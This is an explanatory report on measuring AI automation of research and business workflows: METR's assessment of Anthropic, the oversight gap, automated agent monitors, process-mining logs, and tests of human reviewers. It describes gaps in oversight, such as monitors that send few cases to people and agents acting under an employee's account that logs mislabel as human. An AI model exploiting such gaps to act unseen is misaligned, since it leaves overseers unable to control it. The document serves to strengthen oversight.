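In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a convenient score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

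These authors knew the questions better than anyone, though they may also have preferred their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a research workflow can complete its engineering steps without people and still produce a result that experts won't accept. Agents probably do better when they can measure their progress, as they could in Anthropic's project. On an open question, somebody has to judge whether the answer is good, and in both cases that judgement changed the outcome.

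### Faster research with people still involved

In November 2026, METR published an outside check on Anthropic's claims, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation.

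According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. METR and the company both found that most of the speed-up came from AI that helped researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

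Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

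If METR is right, a company can double its pace of research before any of its research workflows run without people. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had already objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. A firm or regulator that waits for the first fully autonomous project could therefore miss most of the speed-up. A large speed-up, however, does not prove that people are no longer involved.

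Other measures of speed give different multiples. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that people often misjudge such gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked from the eightfold rise in code instead. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. None of these multiples measures how many steps still involve a person.

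### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies. Several of them concern the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in an AI's code. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, because a company with enough experts and tools may still decide not to use them.

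Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers to spend more time on review, and agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to examine than a person's. But agents also produce more work to check, and if a company then employs fewer researchers, it has fewer people to check it. Researchers who no longer handle the code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find faults in it.

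Anthropic's September figures give a partial view of the oversight it achieves. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents worked at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. People could not have done this job, because at ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would occupy more than 17,000 people full-time for a month.

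A second system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people, so about 99.95% of the flagged transcripts pass through this monitoring without human review. That figure covers only one of the checks on the research, since the engineers who started the agents may still read the results.

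That share could be reasonable if the 50 cases include nearly everything that matters. The counts can't show whether they do, since there may be few blocked actions or serious cases because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses a lot. The same problem arises with a human reviewer who seldom corrects anything.

### Five measures that could show accumulation

Five of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose could help to show whether separate automations are adding up.

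| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | A shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI | Misses thinking away from the screen, and cannot show how attentive a reviewer is |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether staff adopt AI recommendations with little change | Depends on staff's own judgement, and they may play down the AI's part |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with human approval and which without | Shows what is allowed, not how often it happens or how carefully people approve |
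| Headcount | Whether fewer researchers remain, and in which teams | Also changes with funding and strategy, and may rise until automation is complete |
| Capital share | Whether computing makes up more of the research budget and staff less | Also rises when chips cost more or a company trains a larger model |

Headcount is the easiest measure to misread. Chan and colleagues expect it to stay high, or even grow, as long as human work limits the pace, for the reason Gans and Goldfarb give. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a board that looked only at staff numbers would have seen more reviewers and missed that human review was thinning out.

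Time records would have been more informative there, especially if they separated reading AI-written code from other work. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month reviewing 200 changes, and a year later spends 150 hours a month reviewing 600. Total review time has risen by half, but the time per change has fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Managers would still have to find out whether 15 minutes is enough, since better tools might let reviewers do the same work in less time.

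Permission lists most directly address the problem of separate purchases. One team might let agents write code without asking, a second might let them merge it after an automated review, and a third might let them release it. Each permission looks limited when a manager reads it on its own. A list covering all three teams would show that a change could now reach users without anyone approving it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compile these lists across teams and update them regularly, and consider this one of the easier measures to start with.

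The high-stakes survey would cover decisions that such a list may leave out, such as when to begin a large training run or how to divide computing power among teams. After each decision, staff would state whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. A person would still sign every decision, but if the answers showed that staff nearly always adopted the AI's recommendation, the company would have reason to examine whether the signers were exercising their own judgment.

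Companies more commonly publish their models' scores on research tasks and on tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage, than the five measurements in the table. Anthropic has also published staff surveys, but its three September measurements include none of the five. The closest is the share of computing power that goes to safety work, which was about 6% of the computing for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself drives. This differs from the capital share, which compares spending on computing with the whole research budget.

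Commercial secrecy explains part of this. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because the answers could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that governments collect the survey answers and the capital share in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and let them monitor key metrics.

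### Trade matching as a comparison

Share trading has better figures because the regulator asks for them. DTCC's yearly report, for example, gives the percentage of volume on its matching platform that goes through the workflow with automatic affirmation. DTCC runs the platform, so the measurement isn't independent, but it shows the route that trades take, which a percentage of code or tasks cannot show.

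A software company could publish a similar figure, the percentage of released changes that no person wrote, reviewed or approved. It would first have to decide whether the engineer who requested a change counts as part of the workflow. If she doesn't, an agent that repairs an export button at her request has completed the workflow without people, just as a telephone call needed no operator once callers dialled the number themselves.

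## What can an organisation's own records reveal?

Most business software keeps a history of what it did, when, and under whose account. The invoice company has such a history for each of its five tools and for its accounts system. No single history shows whether a person took part in paying a given invoice, but an analyst can find out by joining them. This technique, called *process mining*, reconstructs how work ran in practice from an *event log*, which lists every step in each case, when it happened, and who or what did it.

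Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, in *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, require every event in a log to refer to an activity, a case and a performer, and the events to be in order. *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (2022) gives only a time, an activity and a case identifier as the general requirement. A company can therefore spend years mining its logs for delays without recording who or what did each step, which is the information it needs to tell whether people are still involved.

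### Rebuilding the path of an invoice

The analyst collects the logs from all the systems and puts them in a common format. She joins the records with the same invoice number, labels each event as human, machine or unknown, and sorts the events by time. The result might look like this for an invoice that didn't match its order, in the month before the company bought its approval tool.

| Time | Step | Source of the record | Label |
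|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | Register | Document reader | Machine |
| Monday 09:02 | Extract data | Document reader | Machine |
| Monday 09:03 | Match to order | Matching tool | Machine |
| Monday 09:03 | Assign to account | Matching tool | Machine |
| Tuesday 14:10 | Resolve mismatch | Supplier-query agent | Machine |
| Wednesday 10:30 | Approve | Accounts system | Human |
| Thursday 06:00 | Pay | Bank's payment service | Machine |
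| Friday 06:00 | Reconcile | Bank's payment service | Machine |

She does the same for every invoice that arrived that month, calculates a few measures for the whole workflow, and repeats this monthly.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a case. *Event Log Generation* (2022) gives the example of a hospital that wants to study the medication of patients with lower back pain. The patient number is a convenient case identifier because every record has one, but using it also brings in the painkillers that a patient took for a broken arm. Purchasing has a similar problem. In *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a purchasing log from a multinational maker of paints and coatings, a single order for rent can have 12 invoices. If each invoice has a 90% chance of going through untouched and the analyst treats the order as the case, only 28% of such orders (0.9^12) will be untouched. Newer *object-centric*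 logs store orders and invoices separately and link each event to all the objects it concerns, so she can count either from the same data.

Mismatched clocks can also make events appear out of order. In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019) analysed that purchasing log and noticed that the timestamps in two published versions differed by five or six hours. If the bank's clock differed from the company's by that much, some payments would appear to come before their approval.

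The analyst should also wait until nearly all of a month's invoices are complete. Untouched invoices may finish within days while exceptions wait for weeks, so an early count would overstate the untouched share. In the largest group of purchases that Porter and colleagues studied, the median completed case took 77 days from order to payment.

### Four measures

The analyst can calculate four measures from the rebuilt paths:

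- Untouched share = completed cases with no human touch / all completed cases.
- Human minutes per completed case = total minutes that people spend on the cases / all completed cases.
- Longest run without a person = the largest number of consecutive steps in a case that no person does or checks.
- Machine-to-machine share = hand-offs from one machine step to the next / all hand-offs. A case with *k* steps has *k* − 1 hand-offs, counting those where the same tool does both steps.

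The next table applies them to the invoice company. The last two columns show an invoice that goes through all eight steps because it has a mismatch. Once the company has bought the approval tool, the tool passes this invoice.

| Latest purchase | Untouched share | Human minutes per invoice | Longest run without a person | Machine-to-machine hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0% | 18 | 0 steps | 0 of 7 |
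| Document reader | 0% | 14 | 2 steps | 1 of 7 |
| Matching tool | 0% | 8 | 4 steps | 3 of 7 |
| Bank's payment service | 0% | 5 | 4 steps | 4 of 7 |
| Supplier-query agent | 0% | 2 | 5 steps | 5 of 7 |
| Approval tool | 90% | 0.2 | 8 steps | 7 of 7 |

The untouched share changes only with the last purchase, the approval tool, which also lengthens the longest run of automated steps from five to eight and puts a machine on both sides of all seven hand-offs. But human minutes and hand-offs had been changing since the first purchase. By the time the company considered the approval tool, human minutes had already fallen by 89% and most hand-offs no longer involved a person.

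The warning would also have come if the company had bought the approval tool first and the bank's service fourth. In that order, the untouched share would first have changed when the company added the bank's service. By then, human minutes would have fallen from 18 to 6.2, and three of the seven hand-offs would have been between machines.

Four invoices in five have no mismatch and skip a step, and one in ten still goes to the manager after the last purchase. Averaged over all invoices, the workflow's machine-to-machine share therefore rises from 68% to 97%.

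None of these measures can predict whether the last person will go. A company might keep its manager permanently, and the workflow would stay at five of seven. But Demirer and colleagues give a reason to watch long runs. They combined data on how people use AI with the order of steps in business processes and occupations, and found AI in consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbours it also did. In the invoice workflow after the fourth purchase, approval had a machine step on each side.

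Human minutes are the hardest of the four to measure. If the log has only one timestamp for each event, the analyst can't tell whether an approval took two minutes or two seconds. Many workflow systems record when an activity starts and ends, but that interval can overstate the time a person spent on it, for example if a manager leaves an invoice open on her screen while she goes to lunch.

### Piecemeal automation in a real log

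The paint company's log covers purchases by about 60 subsidiaries, mostly during 2018. It contains about 1.6 million events in 251,734 cases and separates 607 human users from 20 "batch" users, which are accounts used by automated processes.

Porter and colleagues used these accounts to see where software had taken over, and found that it had done so supplier by supplier and step by step. Software began to record the receipt of goods for one supplier in February 2018, and took over most of the recording of invoices for another that August. Software that handled one step for a supplier did not necessarily handle the others. Porter and colleagues concluded that the company might have to integrate several separate efforts to automate the process fully.

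They were looking for more work to automate, so they counted the events in which people did one of six common activities that software could also do. These made up 49% of the log. A company could use the same count to find where people remained. The log predates today's AI agents and depends on software having its own accounts, so it shows only that piecemeal automation is sometimes visible in records.

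### The handover-of-work network

The machine-to-machine share gives the number of such hand-offs but doesn't identify who or what is on each side. Van der Aalst and colleagues show this as a network in which each performer is a point and each arrow shows work passing from one performer to another. There is a *handover of work* from John to Mike if John completes one activity in a case and Mike completes the next. Their example log has 19 events in five cases, so one event directly follows another in the same case 14 times. Two of these are handovers from John to Mike, which gives the arrow from John to Mike a weight of 2/14.

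The weights of all the arrows, including those from a performer to itself, add up to 1, so adding the weights of the arrows with a machine at both ends gives the machine-to-machine share. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) counts only handovers between two different performers. Under that definition, the mismatched invoice has four handovers, and the number between machines rises from two to four with the last purchase. But if one AI agent did all eight steps, the invoice would have no handovers. To capture that case, the count has to include the agent's links to itself.

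The invoice network starts with a clerk, a manager and a colleague in treasury. After the fourth purchase, only the manager remains, and all 10,000 monthly invoices pass through her on the way to the bank's service. After the fifth, she passes on 1,000 and the approval tool passes on the other 9,000. A board that saw the network after the fourth purchase would know that only one person stood between the tools and the payments.

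One event can also follow another without a hand-off. In the example log, Mike and John do two activities that can happen in either order, so John needs nothing from Mike even when John goes second. Van der Aalst and colleagues therefore offer a version of the measure that counts only steps that depend on each other. The distinction may matter more with software, because several tools can work on the same invoice at once.

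AI agents can appear in the network as performers, but ordinary logs need extra detail to include them. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) propose a format that records when an agent starts and finishes, calls a language model or another program, and transfers work to another agent. They tested it in an imaginary coffee shop run by four agents. Eighteen practitioners interacted with the agents, producing 371 cases, some with deliberate failures. In the resulting network, the order agent passed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer-service agent 66 times.

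The agents did not always take the same path. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped this step in four. An analyst therefore has to look at many cases, because a single test order would show only one path.

She also has to group the technical events into business steps. Suppose the supplier-query agent makes 20 model and program calls to resolve one mismatch. If each call counted as a step, then before the last purchase, 24 of 26 hand-offs (92%) would be between machines instead of five of seven (71%), even though the work was the same.

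Organisations often keep separate records of agents and people. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how analysts use agents' logs to find abnormal behaviour, diagnose failures and assess how agents carry out their work. These uses mainly concern the agents. The four measures require one record that combines human tasks and agents' decisions, which Vu, Körner and colleagues leave to future work. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, treats both people and software as agents, so a log built on that idea would still need a field that distinguishes them.

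### Where the records mislead

According to *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025), any field in a log can be missing, wrong, imprecise or irrelevant. To an analyst checking whether people take part in a workflow, a wrong entry for who performed a step is worse than a missing one, because there is no gap to notice.

This happens when an agent works under an employee's account, as the manager's own agent would if it approved nine in ten invoices under her name. Timing can reveal such an agent. In the paint company's log, Porter and colleagues found that a few events under human accounts recurred on a fixed schedule, such as midnight every Sunday. This test would miss an agent that worked office hours at a human pace.

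Bulk approvals have a similar effect. If the manager selects 300 invoices and approves them with one click, the log contains 300 human approvals. At her usual two minutes each, they would have taken ten hours. TU Eindhoven's *Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC)* describes this problem in a log of 43,809 applications for yearly direct payments. Some automatic actions are labelled in the log, but others are apparent only because one user performs many actions at about the same time. *Retrieving batch organisation of work insights from event logs* (Martin et al.) presents an algorithm for finding such batches. The analyst could label these batches separately and report the untouched share with and without them. Other tests are needed to determine whether the manager examined the invoices she approved one at a time.

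E-mail and telephone calls cause the opposite error by hiding human work. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that events can be missing from a log when people do an activity by hand or in another system. E-mail leaves a record, but it is hard to tell a message containing a loan decision from one arranging a meeting. Suppose a clerk telephones suppliers about 500 of the 9,000 invoices that look untouched. The true untouched share is then 85%, not 90%, but a company relying on the log may decide that it no longer needs the clerk.

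*Process Mining for Unstructured Data* (2024) reports that some systems cannot log a case number for their events, so analysts have to construct one. The bank might combine several invoices from one supplier into a single payment. An agent's log might treat each conversation as a case, as the format by Vu, Körner and colleagues does, so 50 supplier queries in one conversation would look like one case.

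Leaving out invoices that the analyst cannot trace can bias the result. Suppose she cannot trace 600 of 10,000 invoices, and people handled 400 of those 600. Among the other 9,400, she finds 8,800 that no one handled, or 93.6%, although the true share of all 10,000 is 90%. To avoid false precision, she can report a range, from 88% if people handled all the untraced invoices to 94% if they handled none.

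A supplier may also withhold its logs. If the bank reports only that it has paid an invoice, the company cannot know whether someone at the bank checked the payment for fraud. It can claim only that none of its own staff touched the invoice. When buying the service, the company could ask for a record of each step that gives the invoice number, the time and whether a person or a machine did the work. This would reveal little about how the service works. If the bank refused, monthly totals of human and machine steps would still help.

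The format matters too. Vu, Körner and colleagues warn that proprietary formats tie customers to one vendor. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining process mining with methods that learn from data while protecting privacy. This might eventually make suppliers more willing to share data, but the paper is only a research agenda.

### Agent identities and registers

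If every agent had its own account, the analyst could look up the right label instead of guessing it from the timing. Each event should name both the agent that acted and the person or department that authorised it. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a traceable chain from the human who delegates a task, through the agent's plans and decisions and any approvals, to the final action. The manifesto describes how to build and standardise such records as a research problem that is still open.

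The company also needs a register that lists each agent's account, owner, language model and permissions. The most useful entry for detecting workflows without people would be the steps before and after the agent in each workflow.

The register could also reveal checks that are not independent. Porter and colleagues found 3,384 completed cases, worth €61.4 million, in which the same person had created an order item and recorded the receipt of the goods, although these steps are supposed to check each other. A similar search of the register would show whether the document reader and the approval tool ran on the same language model.

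Identities and registers would not reveal telephone calls, explain bulk approvals, or detect an agent that clicks through the accounts system in an employee's logged-in browser session. Introducing them may also make a company's figures jump. On the day the manager's agent got its own account, the measured untouched share would rise from 0% to 90%, although the work had not changed. The company should record that date and, if it can, correct the earlier labels.

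### When the work has moved

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that people have gone when their work has only moved. After the fifth purchase, staff spend 0.2 minutes per invoice on the eight steps, or about 33 hours a month. This excludes the time of the people who repair the tools and those who correct wrong payments.

Canale proposes a complete account of the human hours in an automated workflow:

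Human hours = *N* × [*q* × *E* + (1 − *q*) × *R* + *W*] + *B*

*N* is the number of cases and *q* the share that goes to people as exceptions. *E* is the time people spend on an exception, *R* the time they spend reviewing an ordinary case, and *W* the average rework per case. *B* is the regular upkeep, such as support and changes to the rules. The company compares the total with the hours the same number of cases took before automation, including upkeep. The total includes work that moves to another department or a supplier.

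Exceptions can account for a much larger share of the work than of the cases. If 20% of cases go to people, and these cases took twice as long as the average before automation, they made up 40% of the original labour. If each now takes 50% longer, perhaps because staff first have to work out what the software did, they use 60% of the original hours. The software then handles 80% of the cases but saves only 40% of the labour, minus any time spent on review, rework or upkeep.

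Canale uses invented figures to show how widely staffing needs can vary even when the same share of cases goes to people. A group of review teams starts with the equivalent of 140 full-time staff. About 23% of cases are exceptions, and these take 47% of the labour. Under four sets of assumptions about review, rework, upkeep and the difficulty of exceptions, the teams then need the equivalent of 44, 85, 89 or 169 full-time staff. The share of cases handled without people therefore can't show on its own whether a company needs fewer workers.

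A company-wide total can hide an increase in one workflow. In another of Canale's examples, a team handles five reviews a month of one kind and 95 of another. Automation cuts the team's total from 2,400 hours to 994, but the time for the five reviews rises from 120 hours to 174 because it now includes 66 hours of upkeep.

The same account for the invoice company might look like this, with invented figures for everything outside the eight steps. The approval tool sends the manager 1,000 invoices a month. These are the difficult ones, which take her ten minutes each instead of two, or 167 hours in total. Correcting 100 wrong payments at 90 minutes each takes another 150 hours, and two people in the IT department spend 300 hours between them on the tools. The total is 617 hours, or 3.7 minutes per invoice instead of 0.2. The company has still saved most of the original 3,000 hours, but about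 half of the remaining work is now done by the IT department, which doesn't handle invoices.

The analyst should therefore report the time people spend on individual cases separately from the time they spend supporting the workflow. Adding the two together could make it look as if people still examined the invoices, when some of those hours were the IT staff's, and leaving out the support time might lead the company to think that the workflow no longer needed anyone.

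Canale suggests that, before buying a tool, a company apply its proposed rule for exceptions to past cases with known handling times, to see how much of the labour the exceptions took. The company will not know how long exceptions take with the tool in use until people start handling them.

### Privacy and who should own the measures

An event log can also show how fast each employee works. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned of this and thought it important that employees know about the logging and any use of it to monitor their performance. They also noted that an analyst can hide people's identities and still reconstruct the process. Privacy law differs between countries and has changed since they wrote. Hiding identities remains practical here because the four measures need only a human or machine label. The handover network needs a consistent code for each performer, which gives little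 protection if only one manager approves invoices.

Measuring human minutes requires the closest observation of staff. Timing a sample of cases for two weeks a year would be less intrusive than recording everyone's screen constantly, though it would miss changes between samples. Agents' logs may also contain personal data from messages people send to the agents, so Vu, Körner and colleagues recommend collecting no more than necessary. *PMAx* (2026), which presents a set of AI agents for process mining, notes that real event logs also typically contain highly sensitive data about the organisation.

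Staff may also object because an employer could use an invoice log to build AI replacements for its clerks. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) turned eight years of records from an open-source software project, more than 21,000 events, into AI agents, though these were meant to work alongside the project's developers. Clerks who suspected they might be replaced might do more of their work by telephone, which would make the log less accurate. A written promise not to use the log to build replacements or rate individuals would protect both the staff and the accuracy of the measures.

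The people who calculate the measures may also have an interest in the result. A department with a target for its untouched share can meet the target by having people do their work where the log doesn't record it. A supplier will want its tool to look successful. A process owner sees the whole workflow, but may have commissioned the tools herself.

The process owner could produce the figures each month, since she knows the workflow best, and internal auditors could set the definitions and check the labels. The board should receive the figures for each workflow, because it can decide to keep or restore a human step no matter which department paid for the tools. It could also set the levels at which the figures trigger a review.

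To check the labels, the auditors could take a random sample of invoices that the log shows as untouched and ask everyone who might have handled them whether they did. If 5% of these labels were wrong, a sample of 20 invoices would have a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. They should also sample approvals under human accounts and ask the manager whether she or her agent approved each invoice.

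## How can one test whether the remaining people still matter?

Even if the auditors confirm that the manager herself approved every invoice credited to her in the log, they still don't know whether she read any of them, and a more detailed log might not help. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish the tasks in which participants fixed a silent defect from those in which they missed it. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, so an employer who judged them by activity might have mistaken the best reviewing for idleness. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much either, since they were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

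The company can start with the override rate, which it can calculate from existing records alone. To learn more, it has to plant errors, skip some reviews, temporarily stop the staff's work, or question the staff about what they approved.

### Override rates

The *override rate* is the share of a machine's outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose the auditors check 300 of the manager's invoice reviews and find no overrides. If her true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be only about 5% (0.99^300), so they can be 95% confident that her true rate is below about 1%. For any large number of reviews without an override, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of reviews.

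As with any low correction rate, this says little about the manager, because a perfect machine and an absent-minded reviewer both produce that record.

The override rate is more useful if the company has two reviewers and divides the invoices between them at random, so that both face the same error rate. If one overrides 3% and the other 0.2%, either the second is missing errors or the first is rejecting good invoices. The auditors can find out which by examining the first reviewer's rejections.

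An average can also hide a group of cases that nobody reviews. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers who use automated tools to score job applicants. Most believed their hiring managers were making the decisions. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers considered the high scorers but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the low scorers. If a manager turns down 30 of 200 applicants the tool recommends and accepts none of the 800 it would reject, her overall override rate is 3%. Her rate is zero among the 800, who have the most to lose, and that puts the true rate for them below about 0.4%.

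Recording overrides costs little. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance for audits, asks organisations to log each one with the reviewer's reason.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone deliberately puts in the work. The auditors might take 100 old invoices with real mistakes, change the names and dates, and mix them into the 10,000 invoices the manager reviews over a month. A hidden block stops payment if she approves one. If she catches 80, her catch rate is 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100)). At the same catch rate, the margin would be about 16 points with 25 seeded errors and about 4 with 400.

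The catch rate and the override rate together give an estimate of how many errors she misses. Suppose she corrects 120 of the month's genuine invoices and catches 60% of the seeded errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot, there were about 200 of them, and she missed about 80. The test takes three or four hours of her time, plus the auditors' work in preparing the seeded invoices and making sure the company never pays them.

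Airports have used this method for decades. In 2000, the US aviation regulator was introducing software that inserts false images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags (Orrd, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, 2000). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was false.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The false images appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false images.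 Seeded errors can therefore identify weak reviewers while overstating how many real errors reviewers catch.

Scoring one person fairly takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener over half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images. The number of images needed rose over time because average scores approached the maximum, which made screeners harder to tell apart. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, but the data could not separate the two explanations.

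Some false images also look unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects or seemed to pass through them. The odd angles made threats slightly easier to find. Without those angles, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%.

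Choosing which errors to plant is a larger problem in office work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. An auditor could get almost any catch rate by planting easy or hard errors. Drawing the errors at random from a file of past mistakes is safer, though the file will lack the kinds of mistake that nobody has ever noticed.

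The auditors also have to count false alarms, since a manager who rejected every invoice would catch all 100 seeds. The airport data did not allow this, because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons such as oversized liquids. Seeding can also raise the manager's catch rate by making errors less rare, which is partly why airports use false images. If the company seeds errors for a month and then stops, the rate may fall again.

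### Removing the review at random

Catching errors is only useful if it improves the results. To measure this, the company could randomly choose which low-value invoices skip the manager's review, and later compare the two groups. Suppose it receives 2,000 invoices under $500 each month and sends her half of them. If 20 of the 1,000 unreviewed invoices turn out to be wrong, and only 4 of the reviewed ones, her review prevents about 16 errors per 1,000 invoices.

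The rarer the errors, the more cases the test needs. If the tool errs in 2% of cases and she stops 80% of the errors, about 720 invoices in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference. At an error rate of 0.5%, each group needs about 2,900. The company also has to search both groups equally hard for mistakes, preferably using an auditor who doesn't know which invoices she reviewed. It can't rely on complaints, because a supplier who was overpaid may keep quiet.

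The direct cost of the test is the extra wrong payments, here 16 of less than $500 each. Such a test is hard to justify where a mistake could injure someone or where the person affected is entitled to a human decision. Limiting the test to low-stakes cases is also its main weakness, because a review that makes no difference to small invoices may still stop a large fraud. The comparison also does not measure deterrence. A dishonest supplier who believes that a manager reads every invoice may not try anything, which would reduce fraud in both groups.

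### Stopping the staff, and stopping the AI

In an *absence drill*, staff stop working on cases for a set period while the machines carry on. Observers note what stops, what continues and what goes wrong in the following weeks. A drill shows whether the work needs the staff. The 1983 telephone strike showed this only in part, because supervisors filled in.

Suppose the invoice company holds a two-day drill after buying the approval tool. Of the 1,000 invoices that arrive, about 900 go through and 100 wait for the manager. At ten minutes each, she needs nearly 17 hours to clear them afterwards. The 900 are more interesting, because if more of them than usual are wrong, somebody had been doing useful work on them that didn't appear in the log, perhaps by telephone.

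The company should have different groups stop work at different times. If the manager and the IT staff stopped together, nobody could tell whose absence caused a problem. A short drill will miss dependencies that take longer to appear, such as the need to repair the tools when a supplier changes its invoice layout.

In a reverse drill, the company switches off the AI to see whether people can still do the work. The ICO suggests having a fallback for system failures, including manual or partly manual working, and agreeing how long it should last while developers fix the fault. At the original 18 minutes per invoice, a month's invoices would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 19 full-time employees. The company has few of them left, so it might give the remaining staff 100 invoices instead. If they need much more than the 30 hours this would take at the original pace, or make many more mistakes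 than before, they have lost some of the skill.

They could pass this test and still be too few to handle the work. With 300 spare hours, they could process 1,000 invoices, which is two working days' worth. If repairs took a week, somebody would have to decide which suppliers to pay first.

### Comprehension audits

The other tests suit work with many similar cases. But in AI research, each project is different, and one project may involve hundreds of code changes and agent runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, proposes oral exams for the people responsible for such projects.

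Independent auditors first spend time inside the company learning its systems and methods. They follow its projects and choose some to audit, partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as fewer review comments. They study each chosen project without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the system does, why the team built it that way, how it fails and how the team reached its conclusions. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

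The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. The test covers what they understood when they approved the work, so anyone who learned an answer afterwards has to say so.

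The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of everything that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't attend in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not hold a failure against individuals.

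One of the proposal's invented examples shows why follow-up questions are important. A team has built a program that tests versions of a model and automatically passes on the best. The team's leader describes the design well and says that the program ignores tests that stop early. A colleague who is asked to show this in the code finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. A version whose test never finished could therefore be selected, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change to the code.

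A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If a share *f* of projects would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

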